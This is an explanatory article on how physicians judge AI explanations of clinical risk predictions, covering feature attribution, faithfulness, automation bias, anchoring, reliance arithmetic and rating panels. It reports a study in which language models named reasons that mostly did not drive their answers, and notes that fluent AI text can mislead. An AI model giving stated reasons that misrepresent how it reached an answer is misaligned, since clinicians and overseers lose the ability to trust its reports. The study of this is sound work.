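# How physicians review AI explanations of clinical predictions, and how that review should be organised

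## What a physician is asked to judge

Clinical prediction models estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will experience an event such as sepsis or death. Many are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output, so developers attach an explanation, such as a list of weighted factors, a coloured image, a set of similar cases or a paragraph of text. Hospitals and researchers then ask physicians whether the prediction and its explanation are sound. That request can mean several questions, each of which needs a separate answer.

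In this invented example, a man of 71 is in intensive care with a severe infection. His blood lactate is high, which often happens when tissues run short of oxygen. His creatinine is raised, a sign of failing kidneys. His blood pressure is normal. A model puts his risk of dying in hospital at 35%, and the screen shows four factors and the share assigned to each.

| Factor | Share (log-odds) | Running total | Risk so far |
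|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: average patient | | −2.20 | 10% |
| High lactate | +0.9 | −1.30 | 21% |
| Raised creatinine | +0.6 | −0.70 | 33% |
| Age | +0.4 | −0.30 | 43% |
| Normal blood pressure | −0.3 | −0.60 | 35% |

This is a feature attribution. The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, so a 10% risk means odds of 0.11, and the natural logarithm of 0.11 is −2.20. Adding the four shares to −2.20 gives −0.60, which converts back to odds of 0.55 and a risk of 35%. The shares are in log-odds because a feature's effect in percentage points depends on its position in the table. Lactate raises the risk by 11 points if it comes first and by 17 if it comes last, but its log-odds share is 0.9 in either position, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

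Each share describes a departure from some reference patient. A blood pressure, for example, contributes to a risk prediction through its deviation from typical values (*Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, 2026). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines completeness as the property that the shares sum to the prediction minus the baseline. A different baseline gives different shares. This man's lactate might be unremarkable compared with that of other patients in septic shock.

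SHAP, the best-known method, uses a calculation from game theory. *Pre-AF 13* (2026), which presents a risk score for a heart rhythm disorder, describes each factor as a player in a game whose payout is the prediction. To find lactate's share, the software takes every combination of the other three factors, compares the prediction with and without lactate, and averages the differences. For the prediction without lactate, the software can substitute lactate values from reference patients in general, or values that fit the rest of this man's record. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two options agree only when the factors are independent, and lactate and creatinine often rise together. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If a ranking of factors looks odd to a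 physician, the explanation method may be the reason, rather than the model.

A large share also doesn't mean that lactate causes the illness. The share measures how the model's output changes with an input, given the patterns in past patients. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) describes this as the prognostic question of which characteristics drive the predicted risk. High lactate probably reflects the failing circulation that threatens this man's life. A drug that cleared lactate from his blood without improving his circulation would lower the predicted risk but leave him as ill as before.

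A share can even seem medically absurd. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) imagine a clinic that tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose in patients who were told to fast but ate breakfast anyway. In their formula, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for every unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 on an empty stomach suggests diabetes, but after 100 units of carbohydrate, the meal alone can explain the same reading. Breakfast therefore receives a negative share, as though a large one protected against the disease. The arithmetic is correct, and knowing what the patient ate does help to interpret the glucose reading, but it would be wrong to treat the share as a causal effect.

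### Other forms of explanation

For X-rays and scans, the usual explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay on the regions that most influenced the output. It does not show what the model picked up in those regions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that this makes explanations harder to check for images than for health records. A physician can judge whether it makes sense for "glucose" in a record to influence a prediction, because the term has a clear meaning. A pixel has no meaning of its own, so when the kidney is highlighted, the physician cannot tell whether its shape mattered or something else in the same spot.

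Other systems show past patients or images that resemble the current case. The physician has to decide whether the resemblance matters medically, since two patients can have the same age and lactate value but quite different infections.

Language models can turn any of this into prose. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a predicted risk of death, the factors that an attribution method had picked out, and the patient's values over 48 hours, and told it to write as an intensive-care physician in under 150 words. For one patient with a predicted risk of 64.6%, they print two texts based on different analyses of the same prediction. One leads with a low temperature at hour 47 and impaired consciousness, the other with low temperatures early in the stay, followed by failing kidneys and acidic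 blood. Either would pass as a competent note. Yeo and colleagues warn that the language model has enough medical knowledge to write a fluent explanation from any source, so a good text may not reflect the predictive model's reasoning. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, add that fluent output can convey unjustified certainty.

### Five questions that sound like one

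"Does this look right?" can mean any of the following:

- Is the prediction right?
- Is the explanation plausible, that is, does it fit what physicians know about medicine and this patient?
- Is it faithful, that is, does it report what actually drove the output?
- Is it useful?
- What should the team do now?

Work on clinical explanations often cites a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg for the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. As *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarises their account, plausibility is how far an explanation convinces a reader, and only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives an example in which the two differ. Suppose a flawed image classifier tells sick patients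 from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the picture. A heat map that highlights this background would be faithful to the classifier, although any radiologist would find it implausible.

Checking faithfulness requires an experiment on the model. One test that Lago and colleagues describe is to delete the factor with the largest share and see how much the output changes. If someone replaced the invented patient's lactate with a normal value and the model still returned 35%, the lactate share would be false as an account of the model, however sensible it looked, and nobody could see this from the screen. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the general point that checklists can verify what an explanation states but not why the model produced it.

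*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six language models in this way, none of them among today's strongest. The models answered 150 medical exam questions and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts, and the rate was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). The test is rough because when several clues in an easy case support the same answer, removing one won't change it, which probably accounts for part of that gap. Still, a correct answer in this experiment was poor evidence that the stated reasons had produced it.

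The invented patient shows how the other answers can differ. Suppose a nurse started noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, ten minutes ago, and the record does not yet include it. The four factors match what a textbook would list, so the explanation is plausible. It may also be faithful. But the model has counted a normal blood pressure as a sign of lower risk when the drug is maintaining it, so the 35% estimate is probably too low.

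A faithful explanation can also list factors that don't cause the outcome. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, a 2024 article in the journal *Critical Care*, describes a model of deaths in intensive care that relied partly on visits by a priest. The visits didn't cause the deaths but did predict them, so an explanation that listed them would be faithful. The model's predictions would become less accurate if visiting habits changed.

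An explanation can pass every other test and still be of no use to an experienced intensivist because it tells her only what she has already read on the chart. Lago and colleagues hold that only studies with medical professionals can settle whether an explanation is useful, for instance by having them do the task with and without it and comparing accuracy or speed. Explanations are even less help in deciding what to do. A physician cannot tell from a 35% risk of death whether dialysis would help the patient or whether he would want it, and Cinà and colleagues stress that explanations are in general not a source of evidence on treatment effects.

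Researchers have not agreed on which of these questions to put to physicians. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and found no consensus on what to measure, although most papers settle on understanding, trust and performance. The wording of the questions matters because "faithfulness" can mean different things. Yeo and colleagues had four specialists compare pairs of texts and judge which better identified clinical concepts and which would be more useful for deciding the next steps. Once these answers were final, the specialists saw the analysis behind each text and judged which text was more faithful to its analysis. Yeo and colleagues tested separately, by computer, whether the analysis was faithful to the model. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline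 for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) likewise scores clinical plausibility separately from overlap with the top three SHAP factors, and that overlap measures agreement with another explanation.

### Before use, at the bedside and afterwards

Before a hospital adopts a system, researchers or developers can convene a panel of physicians to rate explanations of past cases. The panel has no patient in front of it, but it has time and sees many cases side by side, so it may notice that priests appear repeatedly in the explanations. Lago and colleagues propose first running computer tests of consistency, plausibility and faithfulness on stored data, then asking physicians to assess the usefulness of only the explanations that pass. The first stage still relies on experts, because plausibility is measured as overlap with a reference, such as lesion outlines drawn by radiologists.

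A physician at the bedside reviews one case, often in minutes, and has to act on it. She does not know the outcome, but she can observe the patient directly. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), participating physicians worried that a system's data would miss bedside interactions, physical examinations, and social or psychological issues. The data could also miss the noradrenaline pump.

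Audit comes later, when the hospital knows what happened to many patients. The *Critical Care* article compares it with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for harm, and recommends that clinicians play a central part. Findings from one setting can inform review in another. Cinà and colleagues suggest that doubts about individual cases can reveal a general fault in the model. For example, if ten physicians report that the model lowers its risk estimate when drugs are keeping a patient's blood pressure up, their reports together can show a fault that none of them could have established alone.

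### Why perfection cannot be the standard

If the invented patient dies, that does not show the 35% estimate was a mistake, although an auditor who knows the outcome will be tempted to call it one. A 35% risk means that, of 100 patients with the same values, about 35 die and 65 live, so either outcome is consistent with the estimate. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is true of even the best possible model: two patients with identical values can have different outcomes without the prediction being wrong. An auditor needs outcomes from a group of patients to show that the estimates are wrong. If 60 of every 100 patients with an estimate of 35% died, the model would be underestimating their risk.

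There is also no single true risk for the reviewer to find. The man belongs to the group of 71-year-olds, the group with severe infections and the group in this particular hospital, and each has its own death rate. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Barreñada and colleagues measured how much a patient's estimated risk varies with the choice of group and related modelling choices. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the statistical method, the way of measuring the tumour, the hospital that supplied the data and the sample of patients. Then they applied all the models to the same 100 women. Even with 10,000 training patients per model, the central 95% of the estimates for one woman spanned 39 percentage points on average. On average, about 11% of the models placed a woman on the other side of the treatment threshold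 from the majority. Yet as a group the models separated malignant from benign tumours very well. Malignancy was common in these data, which widens the spread, so the 39-point figure does not apply to every disease. The study does show that a physician who would have said 45% cannot conclude from that difference alone that a model's estimate of 35% is wrong.

Rating panels have found that competent physicians also differ over the same case, and physicians are generally required by law to provide competent care, not to achieve a good outcome. Even the recorded outcome can be misleading. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a senior endocrinologist judged a handful of patients from their last two clinical notes, before and after reading a model's explanations. In one case, the endocrinologist agreed with the model even though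 its prediction contradicted the recorded outcome. The disease may have appeared only after the record ended.

It is reasonable to ask a reviewer for a judgement with reasons, based on the information available at the time. For the invented patient, a reviewer might write, "The risk is probably above 35%, because noradrenaline is holding up his blood pressure and the model does not have that information." This is a good review even if the patient survives to discharge.

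### How the output can pull the judgement

The reviewer also sees the number she is supposed to check. Suppose that, without the screen, the physician who noticed the noradrenaline would have put the risk near 60% and called a senior colleague. Instead, she sees 35% and four sensible factors, and does not call. This is automation bias, which means following a wrong automated output when one's own judgement would have been right or better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, traces the idea to aviation research. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. If the hospital's system sounded an alarm only above 40%, and she stayed away because she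 heard none, that would be an error of omission.

Under-reliance is the opposite failure. Without the noradrenaline, 35% would be a well-founded estimate. But because the man is chatting and looks well, the physician might dismiss it as another false alarm and move him to an ordinary ward, where nobody repeats the lactate test. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, lists dismissed alerts among the signs of under-reliance. It also reports that clinicians' trust sometimes collapsed after they saw a system err, even when its performance stayed within expected bounds. Clinicians would be likely to react this way if they expected probabilistic predictions never to be wrong.

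Deferring to a model is not wrong in itself. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), it depends on how good the advice is and on what reasons the person has for following it. But the physician has to decide before she knows whether the recommendation is good.

Anchoring, the pull of the first answer seen on later judgement, is harder to notice because it affects even people who disagree with the output. The physician sees 35%, remembers the noradrenaline, corrects upwards and stops at 45%. Without the number she would have said 60%. She has rejected the model's estimate, but her own is still most of the way towards it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a study of trainee teachers, suggests that early advice can also shape how a person pictures the problem by directing attention to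 particular cues. A physician who has just read "lactate, creatinine" may examine the circulation and the kidneys first and only later the abdomen, where the infection started. Anchoring can't be detected in a single case like this, because no one can observe what she would have said without the number. Detecting it requires comparing physicians who saw the number with physicians who did not, or one physician's judgements before and after seeing it.

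## Theory: when a review can catch a wrong prediction

The harm from automation bias and under-reliance depends on how often the AI is right. The arithmetic below applies to outputs that later turn out right or wrong, such as "this patient has sepsis", not to a single risk estimate of 35%.

### What the average hides

Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *k* the probability that the physician's final answer is right when the AI is right, and *c* the probability that her answer is right when the AI is wrong. Then:

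final accuracy = *ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose an AI is right about 800 of 1,000 patients (*a* = 0.80). The physician keeps 92% of the right answers, which makes 736, and corrects 60% of the 200 errors, which makes 120. Her accuracy is 85.6%. Now suppose she gets used to the system and corrects only 45% of its errors, or 90. She still keeps 736 right answers, so her accuracy is 82.6%. Her correction rate has fallen by 15 percentage points but her accuracy by only 3, and a hospital that tracked only accuracy might not notice. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same fall in her correction rate would lower her accuracy by less than one point.

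Average accuracy can also improve for opposite reasons. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) imagine people who follow half the advice of an AI that is right 70% of the time, but cannot tell which half to follow. Two explanations each raise their accuracy from 50% to 60%. The values of *k* and *c* follow from the paper's figures.

| | AI advice followed | *k* | *c* | Final accuracy |
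|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| First explanation | 30% | 43% | 100% | 60% |
| Second explanation | 90% | 86% | 0% | 60% |

With the first explanation, people reject much good advice but catch every error. With the second, they catch no errors, so their review has no safety value.

Many explanations probably raise *k* and lower *c* together, because they make people more willing to agree. Such an explanation improves accuracy only if

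*a* × (gain in *k*) > (1 − *a*) × (loss in *c*)

At *a* = 0.80, each percentage point of *k* is worth four points of *c*, so a gain of just over 3.75 points in *k* outweighs a 15-point loss in *c*. At *a* = 0.95, a gain of 0.8 points is enough. The more accurate the AI, the more easily an explanation that only makes physicians agree more often will pass a test of average accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that people who can't tell good advice from bad still become more accurate by following more of it, as long as the AI is right more than half the time, but that they can never do better than the AI alone. To beat the AI, a physician has to correct more wrong answers than the number of right answers she changes to wrong ones. With *a* = 0.80 and *k* = 0.92, she changes 64 of the AI's 800 right answers in every 1,000 to wrong ones, so she must correct more than 64 of its 200 errors,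 or 32%.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off of this kind, although among lay people judging the asking prices of used cars. The 240 participants used an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict, and others also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications. The extra detail made participants more willing to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, which raised *k* from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered *c* from 41.9% to 35.8%. The formula gives a gain of 3.7 points and a loss of 1.5, so accuracy rose by about 2.2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

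Counting errors also treats them as equally bad. Suppose an explanation raises *k* by 5 points and lowers *c* by 15, with *a* = 0.80. Out of every 100 patients, four more get the right decision because of the first change and three fewer because of the second, so accuracy improves. But if the four are spared unnecessary antibiotics and the three are left with untreated sepsis, the explanation does more harm than good on any reasonable weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore scores decisions by their expected payoff and compares them with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It measures separately the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to distinguish cases where the physician should follow it from cases where she shouldn't. She needs to know the AI's track record to correct the first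 problem and needs evidence about the individual patient to correct the second.

### Explanations as a way of checking

An explanation could raise *c* by making the AI's answer easier to verify. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help with a decision only to the extent that they do this. The paper's example is a maze. If the AI says only that a path to the exit exists, a person has to solve the maze herself to check. If the AI also draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. She accepts the answers that pass and spends her effort on the rest, so the pair can do better than either the person or the AI alone, even when the AI is the weaker of the two.

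Small changes to the task remove this advantage. If the drawn path runs through a wall, she knows that this path is bad, but another may exist. If she must find the nearest of three exits, a path to one of them is little help, because she needs the shortest path to each. A physician who reads four good reasons for sepsis has much the same problem, because she has seen no reasons for the alternatives.

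To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such result, and in three, people achieved it with just a prediction and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but the reasoning is partly circular because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. They counted written rationales as verifiable for trivia questions but not for logic problems.

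In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a later, harder test with university students, not physicians. They chose questions on which the AI was right 60% of the time. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, students who saw only the AI's answer kept 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its errors. With a language model's explanation, students kept 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. The formula gives accuracies of 48.5% without the explanation and 72.5% with it. Both *k* and *c* rose, so the explanation did more than make students more likely to agree with the AI.

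On visual puzzles, the same kind of explanation did not improve accuracy over the bare answer. Students who read it corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, against 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option. The differences in error recovery across formats were not significant (p = 0.055), with only 20 students in each group, so they don't establish that fluent text persuaded the first group into mistakes. If the verification argument is right, the explanation may have failed to help because it was harder to check. A student can test a written argument against a written question line by line, but she has to translate a sentence about shapes back into the picture. Cohen and colleagues mention this mismatch as one possible cause, but they used different models for the two tasks, so they cannot isolate its effect.

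If the argument is right, whether an explanation can be checked depends as much on the reader and the question as on the format, and most explanations of clinical risk would be hard to check. Fok and Weld point out that an AI can give credible reasons for a wrong answer, which reassures the physician, or bad reasons for a correct one, which the physician may then reject. When the outcome depends partly on chance, no one can fully verify a prediction in advance.

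A physician can still check the premises. She can repeat a lactate test or notice that a scan's highlighted region lies outside the lung. A false premise undermines the prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong when every premise is true. All four factors displayed for the man with the noradrenaline drip would have passed these checks. She would have caught the error only by knowing that the record lags behind the bedside. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who override automatic exposure in snow because they know the camera fails there, and who need no explanation of the individual picture.

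*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) counts a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error, however cleverly the model answers. For example, if a conference schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, checking one requirement at random has a 5% chance of exposing the fault, and checking ten different ones at random has a 50% chance. The choice has to be random because, if the model picks the requirements, ten passes may not be evidence that the schedule is sound. The same problem applies to a list of the top factors behind a clinical prediction, because the software selects the factors.

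Adding checks also makes a reviewer more likely to reject a good schedule. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and one failure is enough for rejection, a good schedule passes ten checks only about 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues derive conditions under which several small checks are safer than one large one, but they tested the scheme only with language models in both roles. The chance that checking a clinical explanation will expose an error is rarely known, so for now the theory mainly shows how little a physician learns by approving a list of items without checking them.

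### Why an independent opinion is worth more

A second opinion can expose errors without any explanation, as long as it doesn't simply repeat the first. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of patients, a physician working alone is right for 75%, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 65 patients in 100 and are right about 60 of them, so agreement raises the probability of a correct answer from 80% to 92%. They disagree on the other 35, which include 15 of the AI's 20 errors.

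If the physician instead sees the AI's output first, and adopts it without further thought for 60% of patients while judging the others as before, her own accuracy rises from 75% to 78%, because the AI is more accurate than she is. But she now disagrees with it on only 14 patients in 100, and these include just 6 of the AI's 20 errors. Her agreement is also much less informative, because when the two agree they are right 84% of the time, hardly more often than the AI alone. If a senior colleague settles the disagreements and gets three-quarters of them right, final accuracy is about 86% when the physician judges independently and 82.5% when she sees the output first. A hospital that measured only the physician's accuracy would therefore prefer to show her the output first, even though she would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

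This example overstates the benefit of independent judgement because it assumes that the physician's errors are unrelated to the AI's. Hiding the AI's output from the physician keeps it from influencing her judgement, but both may still misjudge the same atypical patients, and a model trained on physicians' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes. In the worst case, the physician's 25 errors include all 20 of the AI's, and disagreement exposes none of the AI's errors.

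Judging first can also make people stubborn, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that they may anchor on their own first guess. In a study of 27 students, Cohen and colleagues found that each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer, after adjusting for whether the AI was right. This stubbornness protects *c* but lowers *k*. An independent first judgement therefore needs a good procedure for settling disagreements, and trials need to test whether it helps physicians in practice.

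The same reasoning shows why an explanation is not a second opinion. In the used-car experiment, the verdicts on the photographs and the specifications came from the same model. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. Yet participants caught only 25.0% of the errors when they could see that the verdicts agreed, compared with 37.5% when they could not. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not make them more careful. A physician who sees a prediction, a heat map and a paragraph of text all pointing to pneumonia may feel that three sources agree, although all three come from one source.

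### The dispute over after-the-fact explanations

Most explanations in medicine are post hoc: software produces them after the prediction, for a model that nobody can read directly. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, contrast them with interpretable models, such as a short scoring rule, where the function that produced the output is itself the explanation. They argue that a post hoc explanation comes from a second algorithm that approximates the first, and that the approximation must be imperfect, because a perfect one would replace the original. Such explanations give users "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the model works. Changing a few pixels can produce a quite different explanation, and after an accident the approximation may mislead investigators. Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in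 the same year. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, credit them with the further objection that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that anyone should accept that output.

Physicians can also mistake their own reasoning for the AI's. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that bases a diagnosis on the lower left of a mole. The dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes that the AI used it. A heat map doesn't show which feature the AI used, so she is treating a reason she supplied herself as confirmation of the diagnosis.

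Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. They point out that science relies on idealised models that are literally false, and that people rely on human experts' explanations even though experts often misreport how they reached a judgement. An explanation can help a physician predict how the output would change with the inputs. It can also contribute to her reasons for a decision if she knows how developers built and tested the system. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate. To reduce over-reliance, they propose measures such as a 30-second wait or having the physician make her own judgement before the output appears.

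The comparison with human experts is weaker than it looks, because a colleague's explanation can direct others to evidence even when it misdescribes her reasoning. If she misremembers how she spotted a pneumonia, she can still point to the shadow on the film, and others can look at it. The appeal to science is also weak, because physicists usually know where an idealisation breaks down, while a physician seldom knows this about a list of factors.

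But the critics' main premise, that an explanation must reproduce the model's reasoning, also holds only for some uses. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, such faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can verify the answer. A radiologist would benefit from an explanation that points to a real fracture, even if it misrepresents the model's reasoning, but not from a faithful list of a thousand weights. Faithfulness is indispensable for finding a fault in the model or reconstructing an accident, and Babic and colleagues have the stronger case for those uses.

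The dispute now extends to language models, which can explain anything in confident prose. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that their step-by-step "reasoning" looks enough like human thought to encourage people to defer to it, and recommends against asking models for reasons to show users. The students who did so well on logic questions are evidence against a general ban, but they could check the argument from the text alone, whatever its source. A physician usually can't check a paragraph about a patient's risk of death that way.

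Some philosophers think explanations matter little. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) cites Alex John London, who notes that physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. London argues that if a black box is more accurate in tests, a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

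Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that physicians may be justified in preferring a model they can understand, because accuracy in tests is not the same as benefit to patients. The formula can illustrate their point. Suppose a black box is right 85% of the time, and physicians who use it keep 90% of its right answers and catch 30% of its errors. Their decisions are then right 81% of the time. Suppose also that an interpretable model is right only 82% of the time, but physicians who use it keep 93% of its right answers and catch 50% of its errors. Their decisions are right about 85% of the time, which is better than with the black box even though the model itself is less accurate.

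However, these numbers are invented, and the reply works only if they are realistic. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people did not make significantly better decisions with interpretable models than with post hoc explanations. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also argue that if enough physicians refuse to use black boxes, designers have reason to build interpretable models even if the refusal is a prejudice. This is a sound point about adoption, but it does not show that the physicians are right. Their third argument is more promising. It cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that simple models can often match complex ones on structured data such as lab values. Where this is true, designers can build an interpretable model without losing accuracy.

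By the aspirin analogy, a prediction model also needs more evidence than London's side may intend. Physicians trust a drug of unknown mechanism because trials have measured what happens to patients who take it. The equivalent for a prediction model is a trial of physicians using it, because a test on stored records measures only *a*. Babic and colleagues, who share London's doubts about explanations, want regulators to require such trials, at least for higher-risk devices. But for decisions such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would accept some loss of accuracy for an interpretable model, because fairness requires that the rules be clear in advance.

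## Panels of physicians who rate explanations

A rating panel needs only a few physicians and a file of past cases, so developers can hold one long before anyone relies on the system. A trial of physicians using the model also needs patients, time and a hospital willing to take part. The drawback of a panel is that its members give opinions about explanations instead of making decisions with them. How useful those opinions are depends on what the panellists see, when they see it and what questions they have to answer.

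### Four specialists, fifty patients

Yeo and colleagues ran a careful panel to compare two analyses of a model that predicts death in intensive care. One was ordinary feature attribution, which scores every measurement at every hour. The other was their own method, which groups measurements into patterns that recur across patients, such as kidney injury with falling urine output, and identifies the patterns that drove a prediction. The comparison had five steps.

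1. The researchers drew 50 patients at random from the test data, 25 with a high predicted risk and 25 with a low one.
2. For each patient, a language model wrote two short texts from the prediction and the full table of measurements. For one text it also received the five leading patterns, each with a name and a description, and for the other the 75 measurements with the highest attribution scores. Five patterns covered 75 measurements on average, so the two texts had about the same amount to draw on.
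3. Four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, read every pair as "A" and "B" in random order, without knowing which analysis lay behind which text. They could also open the patient's data and trend charts.
4. They chose A, B or a tie on the questions about clinical concepts and next steps.
5. Once these answers were locked, a separate window showed the analysis behind each text, and the specialists answered the question about faithfulness to that analysis.

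Locking a specialist's answers before she sees the analyses matters because the analyses show which method produced each text. One analysis is a list of scored measurements and the other is a set of named patterns. If she could still change her answers after seeing both, she might raise her rating of the text whose method looked cleverer.

The majority votes and the agreement between the four specialists came out as follows.

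| Question | Pattern text better | Attribution text better | Tie | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Next steps | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Faithful to its analysis | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

In the top row, the panel preferred the pattern text by 39 to 4, which seems to contradict the kappa of 0.04. A kappa that low means the specialists agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

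### How kappa works

Kappa compares the agreement between raters with the agreement they would reach if each gave the same mix of answers but scattered them over the cases at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The specialists' answers on faithfulness show why the correction is necessary.

| | Pattern text | Attribution text | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
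| Rater 1 | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Rater 2 | 21 | 29 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 14 | 13 | 23 |
| Rater 4 | 6 | 3 | 41 |

Rater 1 called a tie on 90% of the pairs and Rater 4 on 82%. If each chose at random at their own rates, both would call a tie on 0.90 × 0.82, or 73.8%, of the pairs. They would both choose the pattern text on 0.7% and the attribution text on 0.2%, so chance agreement is about 75%. Suppose the two agreed on 38 of the 50 pairs, or 76%. Kappa would then be only (0.76 − 0.748) / (1 − 0.748), or about 0.05.

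These two raters called so many pairs ties that they had to agree on at least 36, even if they never marked the same pair as different. Given their totals, they could have agreed on at most 46, which would give a kappa of 0.68. When one answer is this common, the conclusion about agreement depends entirely on a few pairs.

Yeo and colleagues report kappas calculated for more than two raters, and Rater 2 affects them greatly. Rater 2 never called a tie, while Rater 1 stated a preference on only five pairs, so those two could agree on five pairs at most. The specialists evidently did not agree on how small a difference had to be to count as a tie. That would produce a low kappa even if their opinions of the texts were similar.

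Yeo and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to this and partly to borderline cases. They point out that two raters who both stated a preference on clinical concepts agreed 68% of the time. That is only slightly more than chance would produce. The four specialists chose the pattern text in 134 of the 174 preferences they stated on this question (77%), and two raters who each chose it at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

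The results in the top row therefore don't contradict each other. The specialists shared a general preference for one kind of text, which is enough to produce a vote of 39 to 4. But kappa measures whether they saw the same differences in the same patients, and there is little sign that they did.

### What the votes support

The four specialists on the panel generally preferred the pattern texts. All four favoured them more often than not on clinical concepts, but the preference was weaker on next steps, where Rater 2 split 22 to 22. These votes are not a reason to trust one specialist's verdict on one patient's explanation.

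It is less clear why the specialists preferred the pattern texts. The question about concepts favours a text that groups related abnormalities over one that lists them singly, and the language model had received ready-made, named groups only for the pattern text. Yeo and colleagues tested the effect of the names, using another language model as the judge. The judge favoured the pattern text by 33 to 15 with the names, but by only 24 to 23 when the names and descriptions were removed. When a language model first sorted the attribution's measurements into named groups for each patient, the judge favoured the attribution text by 39 to 11.

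Yeo and colleagues reply that only their method bases the names on many patients' records, whereas a summary of one patient can use whatever words suit the case. That is a fair defence of the method, but in making it they concede that the judge was responding largely to wording. The specialists may have done the same.

The blinding may also have been imperfect. In an example from Yeo and colleagues, the pattern text mentions "five converging critical illness patterns" and then lists them one by one. A specialist who saw that structure repeatedly could probably guess which texts came from the same method, though not necessarily which method was the researchers' own.

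Each of the 42 ties on faithfulness could mean that both texts reported their analyses well, that both reported them badly, or that the specialist could not tell. None of these would show that the analyses matched what the model had computed.

The specialists compared two explanations of the same risk estimate, but were not asked whether the predictions were right. The panel therefore measured neither *k* nor *c* in the earlier formula, and cannot show whether either explanation would help a physician catch a wrong prediction.

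### Panels that could hardly return a bad verdict

Other panels answer questions that could more easily produce flattering ratings. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects abnormal heartbeats from a wearable sensor. SHAP ranks the factors behind each detection, and a language model turns the ranking into a short report. Twelve cardiologists read such reports and rated their agreement with five statements, all favourable. Eleven agreed that the report increased their trust, nine that they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, and seven that it provided new clinical insights.

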